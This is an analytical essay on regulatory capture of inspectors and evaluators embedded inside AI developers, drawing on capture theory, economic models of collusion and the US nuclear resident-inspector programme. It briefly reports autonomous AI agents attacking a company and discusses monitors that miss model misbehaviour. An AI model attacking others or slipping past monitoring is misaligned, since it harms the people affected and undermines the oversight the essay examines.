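# Regulatory capture of inspectors and government staff placed inside AI developers

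## What embedded inspection is, and what counts as capture

Embedded inspection is oversight by people who work inside the organisation they oversee, often for months or years, instead of visiting it occasionally or reading its reports. American nuclear and banking regulators have used it for decades. In the autumn of 2026 it reached AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI's autonomous agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with something like an employee's access. By mid-October six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had hardware and office space at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators a month later.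 Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained of narrow access, and experts cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* worried that the two companies choose their own reviewers. The fear is that an inspector who depends on a company for access, and works among its staff every day, will come to judge its risks as the company does. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which a firm uses its influence to steer oversight away from the public interest and towards its own.

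### Five kinds of placement

People who check on a company from inside it can hold quite different positions, depending on who employs them, who pays them, where they work and what they may do when they find a problem.

| Kind of placement | Employer | Paymaster | Workplace | Powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resident inspector | Government agency | The agency, often out of compulsory industry fees | An office at the inspected site | Legal right to enter, watch and see records; the agency can penalise |
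| Dedicated supervisory team | Government agency or central bank | The same | The firm's offices or the agency's | Can demand information at any time, with wide discretion over what follows |
| Government secondee | The government body that lends the person | That body, or the host by agreement | The host organisation, for a fixed time | Whatever the loan agreement grants |
| Embedded evaluator | Usually a private body | The AI developer, donors or the evaluator itself | Inside the AI developer | Whatever the contract grants, sometimes including publication |
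| Company employee who certifies for the state | The company | The company | The company | The agency's authority to approve, on loan and revocable |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, where much of what can go wrong is physical and has to be seen in person. Being on site matters less to bank regulators. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American bank regulator, stations examiners in banks' offices, while British regulators mostly do not. Whether or not they work on site, bank teams practise supervision, meaning that they may demand information at any time and have wide discretion over how to act on it. The Boeing engineers who approved parts of aircraft designs on behalf of the Federal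 Aviation Administration had much closer ties to the firm, which employed and paid them throughout.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in 2026 come from private organizations, not governments. OpenAI's four are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic nonetheless compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators post resident examiners to the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Both kinds of evaluator work inside the company and have roughly similar access, but their powers differ. A bank examiner can demand a document that the bank would rather withhold, and has an agency to back the demand, while METR has only the rights that Anthropic agreed to give it. One valuable right is that METR may publish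 without prior approval, apart from limited redactions, but no law obliges Anthropic to act on what METR publishes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions.

Public inspectors are often funded by the industry they inspect, but a bank cannot withhold a compulsory fee after a harsh report, whereas a company can decline to renew an evaluator's contract. Funding also varies among embedded evaluators. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly and discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

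### From Stigler to a stricter test

People suspected regulators of being captured before there was a theory of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that oversaw the railroads. He wrote that such a commission would incline more to "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Writers on regulation have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of early capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission did.

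In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that the state designs and runs it mainly for their benefit, typically by keeping competitors out. His examples included state weight limits for trucks and the licensing of occupations. He also proposed detecting capture by finding out who gained and who lost from a rule, then deducing the rule's true purpose from those effects.

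Carpenter and Moss, a political scientist and a historian of economic policy, object mostly to that last step. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They also discuss W. Kip Viscusi's observation that large firms stopped pressing for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they complied with it. Viscusi presumed that the firms now liked the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Inertia, public support for the rule, or the difficulty of changing American law would also explain why they stopped.

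Their own definition is narrower than Stigler's about cause and broader about outcome. Capture occurs when the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen in the law itself or in its application, and application is the part that concerns inspectors. Anyone who claims capture ought to supply:

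1. a model of the public interest that is definite enough for someone to show it wrong;
2. a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This standard is hard to meet. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, notes that most claims of capture are made without any serious attempt to establish cause. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished agency that controlled entry to American air routes, probably comes closest to meeting the standard, but even there they call proof of the third element elusive.

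The first element is hard to establish for AI developers. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. That works tolerably well for nuclear plants and aircraft. But in October 2026, according to Reuters, independent reviews of AI developers had no agreed standards or legislation behind them. Experts also disagree about what oversight should achieve. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and collected 14 distinct goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. In practice, the standard for an embedded evaluator may have to be the developer's own published safety commitments, which is awkward because the developer wrote them.

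Carpenter and Moss require intent even for cultural capture, which works through shared identity, admiration and personal ties and needs no reward. If an inspector slowly absorbs the outlook of the engineers across the corridor, and nobody at the company planned it, that is not capture by their standard. They accept that they may miss some real cases, and consider false accusations the more common error. This seems right as a rule for scholars judging whole agencies, but for a single inspector it excludes what people fear most about long postings. Wei and colleagues require only an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence through some identifiable mechanism, and they allow that a company can take advantage of social ties that already exist. Their test is more usable for inspection because it requires evidence that the firm's influence caused the shift, but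 not that the firm planned it.

It is also unclear whether a private evaluator can suffer *regulatory* capture, since it has no regulation to weaken. Wei and colleagues treat private regulators as intermediaries, like academics or the press, and count their capture only when they in turn influence government policy. Applying the term to embedded evaluators extends it from regulation to oversight in general. This is reasonable for now, because the evaluator's report roughly takes the place that an official inspection might have had. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of six AI and chip companies signed a White House document in late September 2026 that promised work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and signalled no government regulation for now.

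### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when special interests reduce the net benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be without it. Capture is strong when the damage is so great that the public would be better off without the regulation, or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency.

Suppose an inspection programme costs 30 million dollars a year and prevents accidents that would have cost 100 million, a net gain of 70 million. If the inspectors grow lenient and prevented losses fall to 60 million, the net gain falls to 30 million. This is weak capture, and the programme is worth repairing rather than abolishing. If prevented losses fell to 20 million, the public would lose 10 million a year on the programme, and the capture would be strong. The calculation ignores the inspectors' motives,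 so Carpenter and Moss accept the odd consequence that officials who care only for the industry could still be weakly captured, provided that the public gains something from their work.

In the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, but they suspect strong capture is far less common. If they are right, evidence that a company has made its inspectors more lenient is usually a reason to change the inspection rather than end it.

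An inspector who finds nothing may lead the public and legislators to relax, a harm that such sums can easily omit and that can exceed the cost of the programme. Olney valued the railroad commission because it satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision stayed "almost entirely nominal". This danger is part of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms make rules or their enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest would recommend. Stigler worried about the opposite, rules that shut out newcomers. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that AI regulation would end up too weak or never arrive.

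### What people mistake for capture

A conflict of interest is anything that gives an inspector a reason to favour the firm. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list several for AI assessors, such as reliance on one company's contracts, shares in the company, bonuses tied to its performance, and later employment by it. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic when it became an embedded evaluator, as Tom's Guide noted, and a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. None of this shows that anyone has softened a finding. Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a quarrel between a father and son days before the father's murder, which should lead the police to talk to the son but is not enough for a court to convict him. Rules against conflicts of interest can still make sense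 before anyone proves a case. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives biased findings in management's favour, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess.

A firm can also persuade an inspector with good evidence. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a developer's monitoring system misses a certain kind of misbehaviour by its models. An engineer produces logs in which the system caught it, and the evaluator drops the point. The company influenced the outcome and benefits from it, but if the logs are accurate and complete, the evaluator has simply learned something. Wei and colleagues stress that contact with industry gives regulators expertise they would otherwise lack. However, the engineer chose the logs, so the evaluator may not know whether they are complete.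 Researchers call an inspector's reliance on the inspected firm for data, explanations and access "information dependence". It often prevents outsiders from telling whether the firm has informed an inspector or manipulated them. A second inspector who has no ties to the firm and can choose other logs could settle many such cases.

Political pressure from the inspector's own government differs from capture. A minister who wants a product on the market may tell an agency to go easy, and the public may lose as much as it would through capture. But the firm has not influenced the inspector, and moving inspectors between firms would not help, because the pressure comes from above them. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation by elected politicians less likely to count as capture than deregulation that an agency initiates, since voters can judge the politicians. The distinction is less clear when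 the firm has lobbied the minister. The companies that signed the White House document of September 2026 had an obvious interest in avoiding regulation, but to call the result capture, a critic would need to show that the public lost by it and that the companies' influence, rather than the administration's own convictions, produced it.

### Knowledge against independence

Regulators accept these risks because embedded inspectors learn things that reports leave out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators embedded in an AI developer can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release, and talk to the people who built it. A firm's report to a regulator contains only what the firm thought to include. Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your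 blind spots".

The same closeness exposes the inspector to influence. An inspector who needs daily help from a company's staff has reason to stay on good terms with them, and may come to share their assumptions or hope to work for the company. Outsiders who want to check the inspector's judgement cannot see the evidence behind it, because the company opens its files on condition that the inspector keeps them confidential.

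Reducing evaluators' access does not necessarily make them more independent. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved beforehand. That rule limits what Apollo can learn and makes it more dependent on the company. Reuters reported talks about barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also take away the evaluators' chance to compare companies. Outside funding, by contrast, could make an evaluator more independent without reducing its access.

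An inspector needs months at a firm to learn where to look, but in that time also gets used to what is there. Some regulators rotate inspectors, moving them to another firm or site after a fixed period. The replacement sees the firm afresh but lacks much of what the last inspector knew.

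## How an inspector comes to share the firm's priorities

An inspector can come to share a firm's priorities by befriending its staff, relying on them for information, or hoping to work there. These causes need different remedies. For instance, a rule that bars inspectors from taking jobs at the firm doesn't prevent friendships with its staff.

### Identity, status and friendship

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American bank regulators so often took the banks' side in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. He argued that job prospects and other material rewards do not fully explain this, because officials may have sincerely believed that freer markets served the public. He proposed that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks.

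Strangers can form a group identity even when researchers sort them into groups at random or by a trivial trait. In these experiments, participants give more money to members of their own group and are less likely to punish them. Trainees on a Swiss military officer course, who were randomly assigned to platoons, trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons.

An inspector at an AI developer meets people with similar training who worry about many of the same things. After some weeks, the inspector says "we" when talking about a release and accepts a colleague's verbal assurance where a stranger would have had to show a log. Eventually the inspector stops asking for the log. Kwak describes a 2010 visit by staff of a new consumer protection agency to a large financial institution. A company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No,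 I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that he or she was from the bank regulator, which typically keeps a team on site at such firms.

An inspector's identity also includes how they see their job. A regulator who sees themselves as a steward of efficient markets will be persuaded by different arguments than one who wants to defend ordinary people against big companies, even if both want ordinary people to be better off. An evaluator who sees the job as helping a developer release a model safely will probably interpret an ambiguous test result more favorably than one who sees it as deciding whether the release is safe.

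Status influences people even when it has no bearing on the question. In one experiment, researchers called some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in effect at random, and other players offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. People also imitate those they admire, especially when it is hard to learn for themselves. Bank regulators faced this difficulty with value-at-risk models, which estimate statistically how much a bank might lose. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was wrong and a new method that famous economists supported.

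When a celebrated researcher explains why a model's odd behaviour is harmless, an inspector may nod at a step that made no sense. After a few such meetings, the inspector may stop asking elementary questions, which sometimes expose a gap in the explanation. Deferring to experts is often reasonable, but these experts work for the firm, and the inspector can come to defer to them even on matters where they have no special authority, such as whether a risk is acceptable.

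On the influence of personal relationships, Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who left a meeting with US Treasury officials feeling more sympathy for them than when he arrived, and judged himself "corrupted, a little". The guests received nothing of material value except cookies. A study of supermarket cashiers better shows why long postings matter. A cashier's productivity depended on that of the cashiers directly behind her, who could watch her work, but not if their shifts seldom overlapped.

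An inspector who works in the company's building will find it harder to write a harsh finding than one who visits for a day, because they will keep seeing the engineer whose release the finding delayed. The inspector may naturally mention the problem to the engineer first, then let her fix it quietly, and then leave it out of the report. No single step is dishonest, and the fault may well disappear. But the inspector's agency never learns of it, so it doesn't know to look for the same fault at other companies.

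Most of the experiments involved small stakes and people who were not inspectors. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody could prove that such influences decided a regulatory outcome, because officials always have several reasons for their beliefs. Academic finance, think tanks and successive presidents were all pushing towards deregulation in those years. His account plausibly explains how an inspector comes to share a firm's priorities, but he does not measure the size of the effect.

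### Depending on the firm for facts and access

An inspector who resisted all of this would still need the firm's help to find anything. A large company produces far more material than an inspection team can read, so its own staff have to select, summarise and explain it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a similar problem among policymakers, who recognise that they lack expertise and seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests.

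Such expertise can be genuine. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. The former officials gave legislators useful information mixed with points that suited the company, and legislators without that background could not easily have separated the two.

Depending on the company for information can also change what an inspector looks for. At the start of a posting, an inspector might ask for the raw logs of everything a model did during a test, which take days to read. The company has a dashboard showing what share of the runs its monitoring system flagged as suspicious, so the inspector begins to use that instead, and before long treats a low share as good news. But the dashboard does not show runs in which the model misbehaved and the monitor missed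 it. The same staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more of the relevant statistics and can always produce others.

Inspectors may also come to depend on the firm's goodwill for access. A bank examiner needs people to answer promptly and candidly, despite having a legal right to documents and even though a bank that seems to be hiding something risks a deeper and more expensive investigation. One expert warned Wei and colleagues that AI developers could respond to official inquiries by "stonewalling or slow-walking". After a critical memo, an answer that used to take a day might take two weeks. The inspector cannot prove retaliation, because the engineers may just be busy. Since time is limited, the inspector learns to save requests for matters that are likely to yield something. Speculative requests are dropped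 first, although they are how inspectors find problems that nobody told them to look for.

Evaluators whose access depends on a contract have more to lose, because the company can decline to renew it. They have to weigh publishing each awkward finding against what they might learn by staying. Withholding a finding can be reasonable, since an evaluator who remains inside may prevent more harm than one who publishes and has to leave. But the same reasoning applies to every finding, so an evaluator who always accepts it will never publish anything unwelcome.

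Inspectors' superiors may also want good relations with the firm. Kwak writes that the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, seemed to be trying to attract fee-paying institutions with the promise of lax regulation. A private evaluator needs AI developers to keep giving it access, so its managers have a similar motive. Other superiors just want to avoid conflict. For example, an inspector submits a critical draft, and the superior returns it with a request for more evidence and milder wording. After this happens a few times, the inspector starts with the milder version, and eventually leaves the issue out. This can happen without the firm ever speaking to the inspector about the issue.

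### The price of silence

Economists have mostly studied a simpler case, in which the inspector knows about a fault and hides it for gain. The standard model comes from Jean Tirole's 1986 paper on hierarchies made up of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In regulation, these are the state, the inspector and the firm.

1. The state wants to know something that only the firm knows, such as its true costs or whether its product has a fault.
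2. It employs an inspector, who sometimes finds evidence and sometimes finds nothing.
3. An inspector with evidence can report it or claim to have found nothing, but cannot invent evidence.
4. A report would cost the firm money, so the firm may reward the inspector for keeping quiet.

It is hard to punish an inspector for reporting nothing, because honest inspectors often find nothing. The assumption that evidence can be verified also matters. Tirole argued that the principal can make no use of a supervisor's report that nobody can verify.

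Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied this kind of analysis to regulatory agencies and interest groups. The condition for honest reporting is that an inspector must expect to gain at least as much from reporting a fault as from hiding it. In symbols, the inspector reports if

R + p × F ≥ B

where R is any bonus for reporting, p is the chance that someone later discovers the silence, F is the penalty for it, and B is the value to the inspector of whatever the firm offers in return for silence.

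A firm will not knowingly pay more for an inspector's silence than an honest report would cost it. Laffont and Tirole therefore conclude that a government worried about captured agencies should reduce the stakes that interest groups have in regulation. In their model, this means contracts that let the firm keep less of any saving it makes, so it gains less by hiding its true costs. For an AI developer, it might mean having to repair a reported fault instead of having the release cancelled. The developer would then have less reason to buy silence, but also less reason to prevent faults.

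When the reward is a future job, B = d × w × T, where d is how much reporting reduces the inspector's chance of getting the job, w is the extra pay per year, and T is the number of years the job lasts. The inspector only has to expect that a harsh report would hurt their chances; the firm does not need to make an explicit offer.

In an invented example, an inspector at an AI developer finds a serious fault. Reporting it would lower the inspector's chance of a later job there by 20 percentage points. The job would last five years and pay $700,000 a year more than the inspector could earn elsewhere, so reporting costs the inspector 0.20 × $700,000 × 5 = $700,000 on average. If there is no bonus for reporting and silence is discovered only 5% of the time, the penalty for silence must reach $700,000 ÷ 0.05 = $14 million to deter it.

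The agency has two ways to lower that figure. A cooling-off period could remove three of the five years, and back-checks by a second inspector could raise the chance of discovery to 25%.

| Safeguards | Cost of reporting to the inspector | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $700,000 | 5% | $14 million |
| Cooling-off period | $280,000 | 5% | $5.6 million |
| Back-checks | $700,000 | 25% | $2.8 million |
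| Both | $280,000 | 25% | $1.12 million |

Back-checks do more here because they multiply the chance of discovery by five, while the cooling-off period cuts the reward by 60%. The 60% figure assumes the inspector loses those three years for good. The rule achieves much less if the company holds the job open and the inspector still works there for five years.

Even $1.12 million is more than most inspectors could pay. F can include a ruined career as well as a fine, but there is a limit to what an agency can take from one person. A bonus for reporting could make up the difference. If the penalty is worth $400,000 and the chance of discovery is 25%, silence costs the inspector $100,000 on average. Reporting costs $280,000, so a bonus of $180,000 would be enough to make the two equal. However, bonuses also tempt inspectors to exaggerate their findings. Tirole's assumption about evidence rules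 this out, but it can happen in real inspections.

Firms could also bribe inspectors. DeChiara and Schwarz (2023) note in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that economists often treat bribes and promised jobs as substitutes, and they compare the two in a model that runs over time. One difference is that a bribe has to stay secret, whereas everyone can see whom a company hires. If lenient inspectors keep getting good jobs there, their successors will notice without anyone promising them anything.

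An inspector may also accept a reward for not looking at all, which leaves no finding to conceal. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is likely to produce information with little effort. Embedded evaluation is slow, skilled work that may turn up nothing, so this kind of collusion probably remains a danger. A back-check should therefore cover both the reported findings and the places the original inspector never looked.

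### Why ambition might make inspectors stricter

The example assumes that a firm dislikes strict inspectors and will not hire them. Some economists expect strictness to help an inspector get hired. An inspector who wants an industry job has to show skill, and finding a fault that others missed is good evidence of it. Officials also gain from mastering complicated rules, because companies need people who understand them. This is called the "schooling" argument because time at the agency trains officials for later work in industry. If these economists are right, d in the formula is smaller or even negative.

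One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by companies. But the expert attributed this to networks and connections, which an official can build without being strict.

Reporting a problem can cost an inspector less if rival companies see the finding. In the invented example, reporting might lower the chance of a job at the inspected company by 20 points but raise the chance of an equally well-paid job at a rival by 15. With a net loss of 5 points, reporting costs the inspector $175,000 instead of $700,000, and at a 5% chance of discovery the penalty needed falls from $14 million to $3.5 million. The inspector gets no such benefit if the finding stays confidential. Researchers cannot tell from theory alone whether the loss or the gain is larger, so they have had to measure this among real officials.

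### Inspectors who believe the firm

The model's biggest omission is sincere belief. Tirole's inspector knows there is a fault and decides whether to hide it, whereas Kwak's inspector looks at the same evidence and concludes that there is nothing worth reporting. A $14 million penalty for concealment would not change that conclusion, because the inspector does not think anything is being concealed. Kwak points out that a regulator who sides with an industry out of self-interest would switch sides for a better offer, but beliefs that rest on identity or prestige are much harder to change.

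Self-interest and belief can also reinforce each other. People tend to adopt beliefs that fit their conduct, because a mismatch causes discomfort, known as cognitive dissonance. Few officials like to think that they trade leniency for a salary, so an inspector who hopes to join a company has a motive to believe that the company is careful. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, also accepts that capture can occur without corruption.

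Back-checks can still catch faults missed by inspectors who sincerely believe the firm, provided the second inspector has not spent a year in the same offices. Penalties are harder to design. If an agency treats every missed fault as deliberate concealment, honest inspectors will protect themselves by reporting trivial faults, and some of the best may leave. But if it punishes only proven concealment, a corrupt inspector can claim to have believed the firm.

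The simple condition leaves out other forms of pressure as well as rewards. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the three-level model alongside others in which firms persuade regulators with selected information or coerce them. A company can silence an inspector without paying by threatening to sue them or ruin their reputation. The condition also leaves out conscience. Many inspectors would presumably report a dangerous fault whatever the consequences for themselves, so the $14 million is an estimate for someone who cares only about money.

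### What experts on AI policy noticed

There is little direct evidence about which of these influences operate around AI. The closest available is a set of interviews by Wei and colleagues, but these concerned American AI policy in general and took place before anyone worked as an embedded evaluator under the 2026 arrangements. The researchers held 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes, one of them with a group. Two sessions were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. Five were with academics and other researchers, and ten were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including three in the EU and one in Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

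| Channel | Interviews that raised it | What it involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which risks, measures and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying officials in meetings, at dinners and at public events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, who then influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps |
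| Status | 7 | Benefiting from admiration for technical experts and executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing journalists and what they publish |

Four experts thought donations and gifts were already an important channel, and a fifth expected them to become one. Only one expert mentioned companies flooding officials with information, and only one mentioned deliberate obstruction of procedures.

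Interviewees said that two kinds of status had an influence. Executives who oppose regulation tend to dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that only the people who build AI systems understand them. Elected officials also like to be seen near what one interviewee called "the cool tech CEO". Group identity mattered less, and mostly followed party lines. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with AI companies the way the bank regulators Kwak describes identified with banks.

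That last result offers limited reassurance, because hardly any officials had spent long periods among a developer's staff when the interviews took place in early 2024. No general-purpose AI regulations were then in force in the United States, Britain or the EU. One expert did see a mild version of the problem among private AI auditors, who attend and speak at the same events as the companies. The counts also measure how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how strongly it affects anyone. Agenda-setting may have come first partly because the interviewees follow legislative debates, where it is easy to see. Most of them did not think American AI policy had already been captured.

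A developer can also influence inspectors by setting their agenda. If it persuades an evaluator to judge safety by the share of harmful requests its model refuses, the evaluator won't examine how the model behaves when it runs for hours unsupervised, and the developer has no need to hide anything about that behavior.

### Conditions at AI developers

Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where regulators resemble the industry's staff and know them socially, where the industry has high status and an appealing social purpose, and where the questions are technical and hard to settle. AI developers seem to meet these conditions at least as well as Wall Street did. A developer that describes safety as its mission may be especially persuasive, because an evaluator who also cares about safety can easily come to see the company as an ally.

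Pay gaps strengthen both material and cultural influence. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel notes that higher private salaries make it hard for regulators to recruit specialists. A wider pay gap increases w in the formula. Kwak thought that the rapid growth of bankers' pay also widened the status gap between banks and their regulators. Lending staff between organisations can ease the shortage of expertise, but von Knebel warns that it raises revolving-door concerns.

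The pool of experts is small. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, who compared the AI industry to the young nuclear industry of the 1950s, thought a revolving door between government and industry was especially likely because AI policy has few credible leaders who are independent of the industry and would not seek work there after a government job. Two others did not think the revolving door was a major issue in AI policy yet. Even the companies' critics can have ties to them. At a conference on the ethics of computing, another interviewee asked a small group of strong critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had.

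Secrecy lowers the chance of discovery, because if only the evaluator and the developer see the evidence, a second inspector cannot check it unless the developer agrees. Rapid development also makes checking harder, since the developer may have replaced the model by the time a second inspector arrives. *Law Proofing the Future* lists rapid innovation among the conditions that favour capture, along with unequal information and concentrated resources.

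Some features of AI make capture less likely. A second team can repeat many tests on the same version of a model if the developer has kept it and grants access, whereas nobody can observe yesterday's shift at a power plant again. Evaluators with a right to publish, as METR has at Anthropic, can also show their findings to rival employers, which makes the schooling argument more plausible.

The evaluators' own convictions may also protect them. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom probably joined because they already cared about the environment. People who join an AI evaluation group because they fear what AI could do may be similarly hard to win over. But many people on a developer's safety team share those fears, and an embedded evaluator is likely to spend the most time with them.

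A government agency can discipline an inspector who hides a finding, and concealment may also be a crime. A private embedded evaluator works in a hierarchy that, unlike the one Tirole described, does not have the state at the top. The evaluator's employer could dismiss someone who kept quiet, but if the employer itself prefers silence, the main remaining penalty is damage to the employer's reputation if the fault later comes out.

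## Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the 1970s. They spend years in the same buildings as the people they check, so the agency has written detailed rules to keep them from siding with the plant's operator. Unlike the private evaluators now inside AI developers, these inspectors work for a government agency that can fine a company or shut down its reactor.

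### How the programme works

The predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a trial of resident inspectors in June 1974, and in 1978 the NRC assigned 20 inspectors to plants, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating plant had residents. The NRC wanted residents to help it learn more about conditions at the plants, check the work of plant staff for itself, and respond better to emergencies. It had about 150 residents in late 2022, some of them at fuel factories and construction sites.

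The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual, calls for two residents at a site with one or two reactors and three at a site with three. On an ordinary day a resident might read the operators' log in the control room, watch a test or repair, and check whether the plant has fixed the faults it has listed. Plant workers can also bring safety concerns to the resident. Someone should cover the site from Monday to Friday, with no gap longer than three working days. Each site should get at least 50 hours of inspection a year at night, at weekends or on holidays, at times the plant cannot predict.

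Federal regulations have long required plants to give residents office space and the same access as regular employees. The NRC normally announces other inspections in advance, but not those by residents. Even so, inspectors see only small samples of what a plant does. They choose the samples by risk rather than at random, on the theory that a company probably has sound procedures if it handles the most dangerous matters well.

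Regional managers help decide what goes into a resident's report. Residents talk to a manager in the regional office several times a week and discuss their findings with that manager before presenting them to the company at an exit meeting. The company should already know roughly what the findings are, under a principle the NRC calls "no surprises". Managers then review the results and may change how the report describes a problem. If the company objects strongly, the inspector tells regional management, but the report does not mention the objection.

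This review can correct a resident who has become too lenient or too harsh. It also gives the company time to argue with officials who did not see the problem, and readers of the report cannot tell whether a finding became milder after the meeting. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings. It did not substantiate the complaint, and found that the supervisor had sometimes come to agree with an inspector. But the NRC had issued one of the disputed violations only as an "observation", and the plant still had not resolved it when the investigation ended. The investigation did not identify a safety concern in it.

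### Rules to keep residents objective

The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, another chapter of the manual, defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" towards a company. Inspectors can therefore lose their objectivity through either a grudge or a friendship. The NRC does not always explain its rules, but most of the reasons are easy to infer.

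| Safeguard | What the rule requires | Danger it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tour limit | No more than ten years at one site (seven until September 2025) | Coming to identify with the plant |
| Social ties | Residents should avoid social activities that involve plant staff, and must disclose earlier relationships | Friendships that make a harsh finding awkward |
| Financial and business ties | Ethics rules restrict owning shares in companies the NRC licenses; inspectors may not recommend contractors or act as consultants to the plant | A stake in the plant's profits, or in work the inspector will later judge |
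| Managers' visits | A manager watches each inspector at work at least once a year, where practicable; senior regional managers should visit every site every two years | Leniency that phone calls and written reports conceal |
| Work elsewhere | At least one week a year inspecting another site | Forgetting how other plants do things |
| Regional teams | Specialists from the regional office inspect particular subjects | Gaps in the residents' knowledge, and habits they share |

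Managers must also assess each inspector's objectivity in writing every year. Among other things, they ask whether the inspector independently verifies what the plant reports, and how plant staff respond to the inspector's questions. This could help a good manager notice that a resident had stopped asking for original records and begun to rely on the plant's summaries.

However, senior managers are also supposed to ask plant executives for feedback on how the NRC's programme works at their site, and line managers ask them about their dealings with inspectors. A plant that dislikes a strict resident can therefore officially complain to the resident's superiors. Managers must check whether adverse comments are valid before acting on them, which gives residents some protection. But a company has no reason to complain about a resident who is too lenient, so this feedback mostly counts against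 strict residents.

### From seven years to ten

The NRC has debated tour limits for decades. In 1997 the commissioners asked for a paper on how to balance objectivity against experience, and the staff reported that residents were less experienced than before and had been leaving at a rising rate for four years (NRC, 1997). From then until September 2025, the limit was seven years. In 2024 the agency introduced a more flexible process that allowed exceptions, but another part of its manual still contained a blanket limit. The NRC Office of the Inspector General warned that such inconsistency could create the appearance of a conflict of interest. In response, the agency removed the blanket limit and kept the exceptions.

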